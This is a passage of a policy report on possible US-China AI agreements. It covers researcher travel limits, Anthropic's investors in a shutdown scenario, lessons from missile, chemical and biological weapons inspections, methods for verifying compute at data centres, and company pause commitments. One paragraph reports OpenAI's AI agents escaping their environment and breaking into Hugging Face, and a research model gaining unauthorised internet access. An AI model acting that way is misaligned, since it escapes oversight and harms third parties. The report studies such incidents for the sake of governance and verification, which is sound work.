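China restricts its AI staff more directly. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared that the visitors would reveal secrets or that Washington might detain them as a bargaining chip. Those who went had to report their plans before leaving and brief officials when they returned. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports.

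In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had ordered two founders of Manus, the start-up Meta was buying, not to leave China while regulators reviewed the sale. The order gave other Chinese founders in Singapore a reason to hesitate before accepting an invitation to Beijing. Such limits also make joint technical work harder, because a Chinese engineer who needs permission to fly to San Francisco may be unable to discuss a test there frankly, or at all.

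Employees can carry secrets in either direction. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese start-ups. An American jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. But most knowledge leaves legally, when people change jobs. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford found that roughly a quarter of about 200 DeepSeek researchers had studied or worked in the United States. More than half had never trained or worked outside China, so restricting visas would not have prevented DeepSeek's success.

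Staff can also resist a policy. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company did not renew the contract. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025, attributed about 40% of his decision to leave to Anthropic's statements about China, including its description of the country as an "adversarial nation".

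A government that wants a developer to stop publishing research or to exclude Chinese colleagues should expect some staff to leave. Staff would probably object less to a promise to report dangerous incidents, since many researchers already want their employers to report them. Researchers might even report an incident that managers had hidden, if the law protected whistleblowers from dismissal.

### A map of Anthropic in December 2026

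Suppose Washington promises Beijing that it will take any American model offline within 24 hours of a serious incident and keep it offline until the two governments exchange reports. For this scenario, the table applies the four questions to Anthropic's main outside ties. The entries for GIC and Temasek draw on GIC (2026). GIC, Singapore's sovereign fund, co-led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, and Temasek, Singapore's other large investor, took part.

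| Outsider | Tie | Could it block a shutdown? | Could it learn secrets? | Whom could it lobby? | Would it lose money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, no vote; at least $110 billion of spending to 2036 | Delay it, as a host | Yes, as host and seller | Washington | Yes, on shares and sales fees |
| Google | 13.4%, no vote; at least $121.3 billion to 2033 | Delay it, as a host | Yes, as host and seller | Washington | Yes, but its own models might gain |
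| SpaceX | Rents out capacity to May 2029 | Delay it, if it hosts the model | Some, as a host | Washington | Little while rent continues |
| MGX (UAE) | Over 1%, some of it with votes | No | Not through its shares | Washington and Abu Dhabi | Yes, on a gain of $20 billion |
| GIC and Temasek (Singapore) | Stakes not public | No | Not through their shares | Washington and Singapore | Yes, on shares |
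| Foreign staff | Number not public | Slow it down | Yes | Managers and the press | Yes, on employee shares |

The companies most able to delay a shutdown are all American. The June shutdown suggests they would not do so, because it took effect the same day even though customers were using the models through several clouds. A shutdown would be harder if the developer resisted the order, so federal officials should have the legal power to instruct the cloud providers directly and know whom to call at each one at any hour.

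SpaceX is the oddest entry because it supplies Anthropic while owning a competing developer, xAI. According to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, it charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two data centre clusters, under a contract that either side can cancel. Cancellation could hurt Anthropic badly, but it would not stop the company from keeping a promise to switch a model off.

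Amazon and Google have the most money at risk. Their stakes were worth about $308 billion at the offer price, so a suspension that cut Anthropic's share price by 10% would cost them about $31 billion on paper. They would probably lobby for a narrow definition of "serious incident". Google might object less than Amazon, because some of Claude's customers would switch to Gemini.

Anthropic itself could afford a short suspension. Zinner puts its contractual commitments for the year from 1 October 2026 at about $70.7 billion, or $194 million a day. During eighteen days offline, as in June, it would owe about $3.5 billion of that while earning less. The $117 billion from the share sale would cover the whole year's commitments, but not salaries and all its other costs as well. A year earlier, the company could have made a much stronger case that a pause would ruin it.

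The UAE and Singapore could not stop the shutdown through their funds, and neither could Qatar, whose sovereign fund Fortune (2026) also lists among Anthropic's backers. Singapore could help with a different part of an agreement by checking who rents chips in its data centres, which American suppliers now have to ask about anyway.

Allied governments whose citizens use Claude would be more likely to object. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June order showed them they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. It predicts that such episodes will encourage some countries to build their own models and others to adopt Chinese open-weight ones. A US-China deal that could take a British hospital's software offline without warning would give countries more reason to do either. Washington could reduce the damage by notifying allies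 at the same time as Beijing, and by letting Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable before its release, help decide when a model was safe to restore.

China has the least direct influence over Anthropic. It has no known stake in the company, and Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-controlled firms. China's intelligence services could still approach employees or their families in China, so an incident report should name as few engineers as possible.

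If Washington promised to cap training instead, a very different set of parties would have a stake in the deal. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases alone. A cap could leave Anthropic paying for machines it was not allowed to use. Chip suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea, lenders in New York and landlords in several states would then have reasons to oppose the deal. Before offering a cap, American negotiators should ask Anthropic's lawyers whether its contracts excuse payment when a government forbids the use of the chips.

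## Opening company sites to foreign inspectors

Satellites can't show what a data centre's chips are doing. To check a cap on AI training, Chinese inspectors would therefore need some access to American companies' premises, and American inspectors would need the same in China. Treaties on missiles and chemical weapons have brought foreign inspectors to private sites, but negotiations on a similar arrangement for biological weapons collapsed in 2001.

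### Soviet inspectors at a rocket plant in Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It let each side post inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, day and night. The Americans chose a state factory in Votkinsk, near the Urals, which was closed to foreigners at the time, according to Lifflander's *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (2012).

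The Soviet Union chose to inspect a plant in Magna, Utah, that belonged to a private company, Hercules. An official history of the inspections, which includes the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, describes it as the only American defence plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously. Hercules had made motors there for the Pershing II, one of the banned missiles, from 1982 until June 1987, and it still made other rocket motors there.

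The inspectors decided what to examine mainly by size. Any vehicle big enough to carry the Pershing II's first stage had to leave by a single road, where the inspectors could examine missile stages and other cargo above an agreed size of 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. They could also watch other departing traffic, 400 to 500 vehicles a week, and patrol the two-mile fence around the 185-acre plant. They had no right to enter the production buildings. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American escorts stayed with them and confirmed their measurements.

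The terms required Hercules to put up a new fence, use a single exit for large loads, and train all employees on the treaty and on security. The American general in charge of the inspections praised the company's cooperation "after a difficult start". Hercules was a defence contractor, so the government asking for its help was also an important customer.

The first 22 inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988 and waited until 5 July to start work, out of respect for the American national holiday. Up to 30 could live nearby. The American side built them apartments with a swimming pool and a tennis court for $1.6 million, which the Soviet side had to pay because the treaty made the inspecting country responsible for housing costs. The inspectors stayed until 2001, according to *Russian Inspection Station*, a local history page.

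Other contractors received shorter visits. General Dynamics served Soviet inspectors charcoal-broiled swordfish at its Convair plant in California but refused their request for vodka, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment*. The employee who organised this hospitality believed it also set the tone for inspections in the Soviet Union.

Votkinsk was harder to monitor. Workers there had assembled both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, and inspectors could not tell the two apart by looking at a closed railway car. The treaty therefore let the Americans install an X-ray machine to measure the second stage of the missile inside. Although the state owned the factory and the treaty was already signed, negotiations over installing the machine were long, and technicians did not fit the last part until January 1990, eighteen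 months after the inspections began.

### How the chemical industry came to support inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers commercial plants as well as military ones. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, the United States had roughly 20,000 chemical plants, and nearly all the ingredients of chemical weapons had legitimate uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint ink that can be made into mustard agent in a single step.

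Some American chemical companies made poison gas during the First World War and later lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use. The industry changed its position after the public outcry over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam. In 1978 its main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, began to support talks on a global ban. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also wanted to influence the treaty before governments finished it, and they knew that opposing a ban on poison gas would look terrible.

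In September 1989 about 400 delegates met in Canberra, including representatives of companies that made some 95% of the world's chemicals. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that manufacturers had disagreed about inspections, mainly because of trade secrets. Companies in poorer countries also feared that a ban on chemical weapons would hold back economic development. The industry nevertheless pledged to work with governments for a ban, and a new industry forum began to meet regularly with the negotiators in Geneva.

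The forum strongly influenced the rules for inspecting commercial plants. In June 1991 the trade associations asked for wider inspections than the negotiators had planned. They wanted inspectors to choose at random among all plants able to make chemical weapons or their ingredients, not only those already handling suspicious chemicals. Most of the plants in the narrower group were in Western countries, so the change would spread the burden more evenly. The US government first supported the proposal, then helped to narrow it because it worried about exposing sensitive military sites.

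Governments also held more than 200 practice inspections. The United States conducted seven, two of them simulations. It used a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana to practise an inspection prompted by suspected cheating. The first American trial took 100 hours of company time and cost $10,000. Industry representatives doubted that figure because a real inspection would involve foreigners and different procedures.

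The Pentagon estimated that hosting inspectors at a large, complicated site with secret defence work could cost as much as $200,000 to $500,000. This was 20 to 50 times the cost of the trial, mostly because there was so much to keep secret at such a site. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the estimate might be too high, since some preparations are needed only once and companies would get better at hosting. An AI developer with military customers could expect costs near the high end.

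### What chemical plants declare and what they may hide

Companies send annual figures to their own government, which passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The treaty sorts chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. The table gives the Office of Technology Assessment's figures and the number of American sites that Senator Joe Biden cited four years later.

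| Chemicals | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Notice of a routine inspection | American sites, 1993 estimate | American sites, Biden in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | 100 grams | 24 hours | A few drug companies, plus some defence contractors | 11 |
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne | 48 hours | 200–300 | Under 35 |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | About 1,000 | About 100 |
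| Other organic chemicals | 30 or 200 tonnes | 120 hours | At least 10,000 | Up to 1,800 companies |

The estimates for the three larger groups fell by a factor of five to ten, probably in part because negotiators had agreed on exemptions for products such as plastics. Early estimates of how many companies an AI treaty would affect could be just as far off.

In a routine inspection, six to ten inspectors check the plant against its declaration. They look at the equipment, check records and may ask for samples. Most Schedule 2 plants have an agreement, negotiated in advance with the owners, that specifies where inspectors may go and what they may test.

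*Managed access* means inspection rules that let a site's managers hide commercial or security secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. Managers can cover equipment or keep the inspectors out of a research laboratory. If a company uses a secret catalyst, it can offer samples of the raw material and the finished product but not of the mixture in between. When managers refuse a request, they have to suggest another way to settle the inspectors' doubts. The inspectors' instrument can also run in a "blinded" mode, in which it reports only matches with a library of treaty-related chemicals.

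Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that suspects cheating can ask for a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, declared or not. The treaty organisation's executive council has 12 hours to block a frivolous request, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours. In the treaty's first 25 years no government asked for one, partly because a request amounts to a public accusation. The system has relied instead on routine inspections, which the chemical industry does not expect to catch cheats. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the International Council of Chemical Associations' paper for the treaty's 2008 review, describes routine inspections as a way to build confidence and says governments should use challenge inspections to pursue suspected violations.

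The same paper reported no major problems with how the inspectors protected business secrets. Companies that had lost secrets would have had reason to complain, so this is fairly good evidence that managed access works, though a company might not notice a careful theft.

### Three years from ratification to inspection

Opposition in Washington continued despite the trade association's support. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) records hearings held that April. The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, pointed out that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect between 3,000 and 8,000 businesses. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had said that big companies get along fine with big government and that they can cope with regulation, which helps keep smaller competitors out. Helms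 also warned that inspectors from Iran and China would demand to see American companies' records.

Biden replied that about 2,000 companies would have duties under the treaty and that 90% of them would only have to fill in a short form. He was right that the thresholds spared most small firms, but Helms had a fair point about who had spoken for the industry. The government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on the treaty in five cities in 1993, and only 110 took part. A start-up that fine-tunes open-weight models may know just as little about what OpenAI and Anthropic are accepting on the industry's behalf.

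The big chemical companies had a commercial reason to want the Chemical Weapons Convention ratified, because it would restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out. The Senate approved it on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and it took effect five days later. Congress didn't pass the implementing law until October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued its rules for industry at the end of 1999. Inspectors first visited an American commercial plant in May 2000. In the meantime, other governments complained that inspectors were visiting their companies but not American ones.

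Congress also limited the inspections in the implementing law. The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and inspectors may not take samples out of the country, although the treaty lets them send samples to outside laboratories. The law also provides for warrants, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel expected to matter only in the small minority of cases where a company refused consent. If Congress added similar exceptions to an AI treaty, China could copy them.

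Export controls created another obstacle. In 1993 some foreign nationals needed an American export licence before they could inspect a chemical plant, and getting one could take six months. Congress had to make an exception for inspectors. An AI treaty would need its own exception from the start, because letting a Chinese inspector see controlled technology in a Texas data centre could also count as exporting it, which is known as a *deemed export*.

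### The visits that drug companies refused

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, began negotiating a protocol that would add compliance checks to the treaty. The draft included yearly declarations by laboratories and factories that could make biological weapons, investigations of suspected violations, and visits to declared sites even when nobody had alleged a violation.

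The American drug industry accepted declarations and investigations but opposed the visits. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, an August 2000 paper by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, reports that the industry thought the visits' value did not justify the risk to confidential information and to a site's reputation. A single strain of bacteria can account for much of a company's investment, and someone who steals a living sample can grow more. A visit might also make people suspect that a vaccine factory had something to hide. The Federation of American Scientists, whose experts wrote the paper with industry representatives, considered the visits essential.

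The industry still rejected the visits, but it and the scientists agreed on several protections for companies. Both wanted managed access to cover everything inspectors did on a site, with site managers rather than government officials deciding what to show. Owners would help write the declarations about their sites and approve them before submission. Companies would comment on proposed inspectors, who would accept standard confidentiality terms.

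On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. A State Department official said a review had found 37 problems with it (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). Mahley argued that inspections would put American business secrets and biodefence programmes at risk and had almost no chance of finding anything useful in countries that cheated. No other country at the session rejected the protocol, but most saw little point in continuing without the United States.

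At a press conference that day, recorded in *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley called it "incorrect" to say that the drug companies' lobbying had decided the matter. He said that government agencies had weighed the draft's security benefits against its drawbacks. A reporter could reasonably have suspected the companies, and nobody outside the government could confirm his account. But the industry's published position gives it some support, since the companies had accepted large parts of the protocol and Washington rejected all of it.

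The government also had secrets to protect. Six weeks later The New York Times revealed that American agencies had run secret biodefence projects, including one that built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have rejected the draft protocol as well, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, said it would have embraced the protocol. Industry pressure probably made rejection easier, but the evidence doesn't show that it was decisive.

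### Why chemical inspections worked and biological ones did not

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's work on why states struggle to agree on restraint helps explain the difference. When outsiders cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also deeply integrated into the economy, that exposes many unrelated business secrets.

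*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their work to AI and recounts their comparison of missiles with biotechnology. Missile silos are large and easy to recognise, and have no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a building full of valuable commercial processes. The INF inspections fit this explanation well. At Magna a tape measure was enough, but at Votkinsk the legal missile looked like the banned one, so the Americans needed an X-ray machine, and the two sides argued about it.

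Chemicals fit less well, because inspectors have been visiting chemical plants since the late 1990s even though chemicals are hard to distinguish and used everywhere. One reason is that inspectors can use a sample to check compliance with the treaty without learning how the company makes its product. The other is that a militarily useful stock of nerve agent usually takes tonnes of ingredients, so a treaty doesn't need to cover small users.

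Neither advantage carries over to biology. Finding anthrax bacteria proves little, because vaccine researchers need them too. The sample an inspector takes away may be the company's most valuable secret. The bacteria in a single vial can also grow into a large stock within days.

Politics also helped the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical industry worked on the treaty for about fifteen years before governments signed it, and stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out. Drug companies would have gained little from the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention.

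Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, so negotiators can set a threshold that exempts small companies, as they did for chemicals. But a model's weights are like a bacterial strain, because a stolen copy is as good as the original. A workable inspection would have to measure the chips' activity without letting anyone copy the weights.

### What an inspector would need at a data centre

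Suppose the United States and China require companies to declare every training run of more than 10²⁵ operations. A Chinese inspector wants to check an American site where 20,000 H100 chips have been working for 90 days. The site had 43.2 million chip-hours available. A run of that size would take about 5.6 million chip-hours at half the chips' rated speed, or 13% of the total. The operator would have to account for at least 87% of the chip-hours to show that no undeclared run of that size took place.

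Inspectors would have to add up the unexplained computing time across sites, because companies increasingly know how to spread training over several data centres. Two sites that each left 7% of their time unexplained could together have done a training run that neither could have done alone.

Inspectors would begin by counting chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that governments could begin such visits immediately, using cameras to check that no chips leave. The count would show how much computing a site could do, but not what its chips had been used for.

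The operator would then hand over a log of every large job. To check the log, the inspector could repeat a randomly chosen part of a declared training run on separate chips and see whether the result matched. This would require the developer's code, data and partly trained model, so it would have to take place in a small data centre that both governments trusted not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and no such data centre exists yet.

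Finally, the inspector would look for work missing from the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests power meters and devices that intercept data moving between chips. These external devices make up two of the scheme's six layers. The other four are security features built into the chips, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could catch a violation that the others missed.

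The table lists the main things a treaty might ask inspectors to establish, including some that they would check at a developer's office.

| Question | Evidence | Secret at risk | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all the chips still there? | Serial numbers, camera footage | How much capacity the military could use | A separate, sealed area for military work |
| Is the log accurate? | A repeat of part of a run | Weights, code and data | A jointly trusted cluster that reports only whether the results match |
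| Is any computation missing? | Power use, network traffic | The timing of experiments, faults in the system | Totals for each week, not each minute |
| Did the company release the model it tested? | Digital fingerprints of both models | Weights | A comparison inside secure hardware |
| Did the company report an incident on time? | Time-stamped messages, interviews | Customers' names, unfixed software flaws | Extracts chosen by the inspector, with names removed |

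Operators of some data centres might accept a simpler check, more like the one at Magna. Training a model across many sites moves far more data over the network than answering a user's question, which sends only a little text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such chips could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to read any code. The limit would suit a site that only serves finished models, but not one where a developer wants to train them.

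Many data centres also have several tenants. Chemical inspectors have faced the same situation in industrial parks, where the site manager may have no right to open a tenant's building. Either each tenant files its own declaration, or the tenants sign contracts that let the manager file one and admit inspectors for all of them. Cloud companies could put a similar clause in their contracts with large customers. Without one, Oracle might let an inspector into the building but have no authority to explain what OpenAI's chips were doing.

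### Why better monitoring may not make agreement easier

Even modest data can reveal a lot. Daley points out that weekly totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that reports of idle chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite pictures, hiring notices and published papers. It could also store the data and analyse them again in five years with better AI.

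Daley fears a cycle in which worries about spying lead a government to restrict access, which leaves doubts about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use these doubts to demand more access, which makes the worries about spying worse. Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that separates the answer to the compliance question from all other information and lets the inspected side check what information has left the site. The blinded instrument in chemical inspections already does something like this. For AI, researchers have shown ways to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but not against a determined government.

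Engineers cannot decide how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, but neither number came from seismology. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Negotiators on AI could get stuck in the same way over whether a site may leave 5% or 10% of its chips' computing time unexplained.

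Many of the tools are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip features and outside devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but they depend on people being willing to talk, and talking is far riskier for staff in China. For the next few years, inspectors would therefore have to rely mostly on physical access, which companies and intelligence agencies like least.

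### Inside a developer's office

A data centre inspection can show whether a company used its chips as it said it did, but not whether managers ignored a failed safety test or withheld an incident report for two weeks. That evidence is in messages and test records at the developer's office, and in employees' memories. The computers that store those messages and records also hold research plans, unreleased models and details of flaws the company has found in other people's software.

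The chemical industry also has some experience with this. Modern plants keep their records in control systems that, as the International Council of Chemical Associations noted, are designed to display information, not conceal it. An inspector who asks about one reaction may see everything on the screen. The industry thought companies could manage this with care, but said inspectors needed considerable expertise to read the data. An AI developer could prepare a separate computer with only the records of the incident being inspected. The inspector should choose the incident and the dates, because a company that chose them could leave out the embarrassing ones.

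Someone also has to decide what the inspector may not see. The drug industry and the Federation of American Scientists would have left this to site managers, who know best which information is secret. For AI, a better arrangement might let the company propose what to hide and make a government escort responsible for offering the inspector an alternative. The foreign government will blame Washington, not the company, for a refusal, so Washington should have a say in that decision.

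### Private assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

American developers have given some outsiders inside access without a treaty. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

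OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These assessors may see far more than the Soviet inspectors in Utah, who never got past the fence. But the Soviet government chose those inspectors, and Hercules could not withdraw their right to be there. Bank examiners also have legal authority, while METR relies on Anthropic's consent. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, it would breach no treaty, and Beijing would have no grounds for a formal complaint.

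Chinese officials can read what the assessors publish, but they cannot send the assessors questions or know what a redaction removed. They also have little reason to trust people whom an American company selected. American officials would feel the same about a Shanghai institute that Alibaba had invited to assess its work.

Private inspectors can help verify a treaty if the inspecting government hires them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States paid Hughes Technical Services, part of an American aerospace company, $1.8 million to run the monitoring equipment at Votkinsk, and Hughes could supply up to 23 of the 30 inspectors. Military officers and civilian officials led the inspectors. China could hire technical experts to inspect American sites, and the United States could send people with METR's experience to inspect Chinese ones.

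The assessors could be useful sooner as practice inspectors. OpenAI could hide an unlogged training run among its ordinary work, and a team from METR could try to find it using only the access a treaty might allow. The team would then list every company secret it had learned. This would show American negotiators roughly how much access they need to ask for in China, and how much their own companies would reveal by granting the same access.

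## Using agreements between companies alongside government talks

Developers can make agreements with one another and with outside assessors such as METR. In 2026 leading figures at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed agreeing on how fast to build more capable models. A diplomat preparing for talks with China needs to know which of these private arrangements could be adapted for a treaty and which could hinder one.

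### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* lists the signatories, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and the Emirati company G42. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese signatory. More companies joined later, including China's MiniMax, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed separate safety commitments with other Chinese companies in December 2024.

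Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that each signatory promised to assess the risks of its models throughout their lives, set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how its safeguards would keep models below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if the safeguards were not good enough. But each company chose its own thresholds, so two signatories could test the same model and reach opposite decisions without either breaking its commitments.

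The companies were supposed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. By March 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, not including Zhipu or MiniMax. In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of the model's safety tests. California has since required large developers by law to publish a framework, so that part of the promise is no longer voluntary for them there.

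The promise to hold back a dangerous model has held up less well. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if it could not show its safeguards were adequate. Z.ai still publishes its weights and has no public framework, so outsiders cannot tell what risk would lead it to withhold them.

Governments did even less on their part of the Seoul agenda. According to the law firm Freshfields, twenty-seven countries and the EU, but not China, said they would develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. The Paris declaration contained none, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

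### Safeguards against weapons that no treaty body reviews

Companies have done their most detailed work on thresholds for biological weapons. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test, in which the developer gives novices a harmless simulation of the main steps in making a weapon. The developer then measures how much more often novices succeed with the model than without it. If the model helps too much, the company adds safeguards, such as a second AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. These filters do little for an open-weight model, which users can run without them.

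In *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, Sofi (2026) describes how this work is spreading to other weapons. Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, with at least five years' experience in defending against them. OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar job. The people hired would decide how to test the models and respond when users' questions became more alarming. Sofi compares them to treaty inspectors, except that they answer to a company's managers, who can overrule or dismiss them.

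The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and decades of relevant experience, but it cannot make an AI company share its test results. The organisation published a report on AI and chemical weapons in March 2026 and wants developers to work with it. Sofi also notes that companies usually publish much less about chemical weapons than about engineered pandemics, so outsiders do not know how well the models resist requests for help with a nerve agent.

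Governments could close part of this gap without a new treaty, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires them to police private conduct. A government could require its developers to report their tests of AI models for chemical risks to the national office that handles the convention, and that office could brief the treaty organisation in The Hague. The briefing would have to leave out the most dangerous questions and answers, since a full report could help someone make a weapon.

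### Pausing alone and pausing together

Anthropic said it dropped its pause commitment because a company that stops while others continue loses its place in the market and, eventually, its influence over the technology. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Centre for the Governance of AI, which Sofi quotes, replied that a company with this view should push for stronger regulation, and that Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own reasoning implied.

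The main condition for a real slowdown, according to an Anthropic report of 4 June 2026 quoted in Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, is that several well-funded laboratories in several countries agree to stop under the same circumstances. Each would also have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that continued in secret could take the lead. Goldstein points out that Anthropic's analysis never mentions China.

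OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of its work twice that year. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the first pause came in August, after the company's AI agents escaped from their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause lasted two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. On 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October.

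The second pause therefore began on the day Bessent met He Lifeng in New York, and continued throughout Xi's state visit. The pause would have been useful to show the Chinese delegation, but neither government could verify it. OpenAI has since said that its frontier training has no live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next frontier model, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend, and it moved more than 100 technical staff to this work. *Anthropic has delayed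 its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). Goldstein puts the average gap between new models at about four months. A 90-day wait would take up three quarters of that gap, and a 14-day wait about an eighth. A company could probably manage the 14-day wait alone, but would want its competitors to accept the longer one too.

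### Perplexity as a speed limit

Companies could base a common limit on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026.

During pretraining a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. To measure its perplexity, a tester gives it text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The *loss* is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

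loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token), and perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four options. Lower is better for both perplexity and loss, and perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own internal source code (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity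 of about 2. Small changes in loss can evidently accompany large changes in what a model can do.

Pachocki argues for the measure on the grounds that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mainly put this intelligence to use. Companies would agree on a lower limit and stay above it until they could understand and monitor their models to a stated standard. Publishing OpenAI's figures helped its competitors, but Pachocki considered shared safety measures urgent enough to justify publishing them.

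Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this part of a wider proposal. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

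### Anthropic's reply

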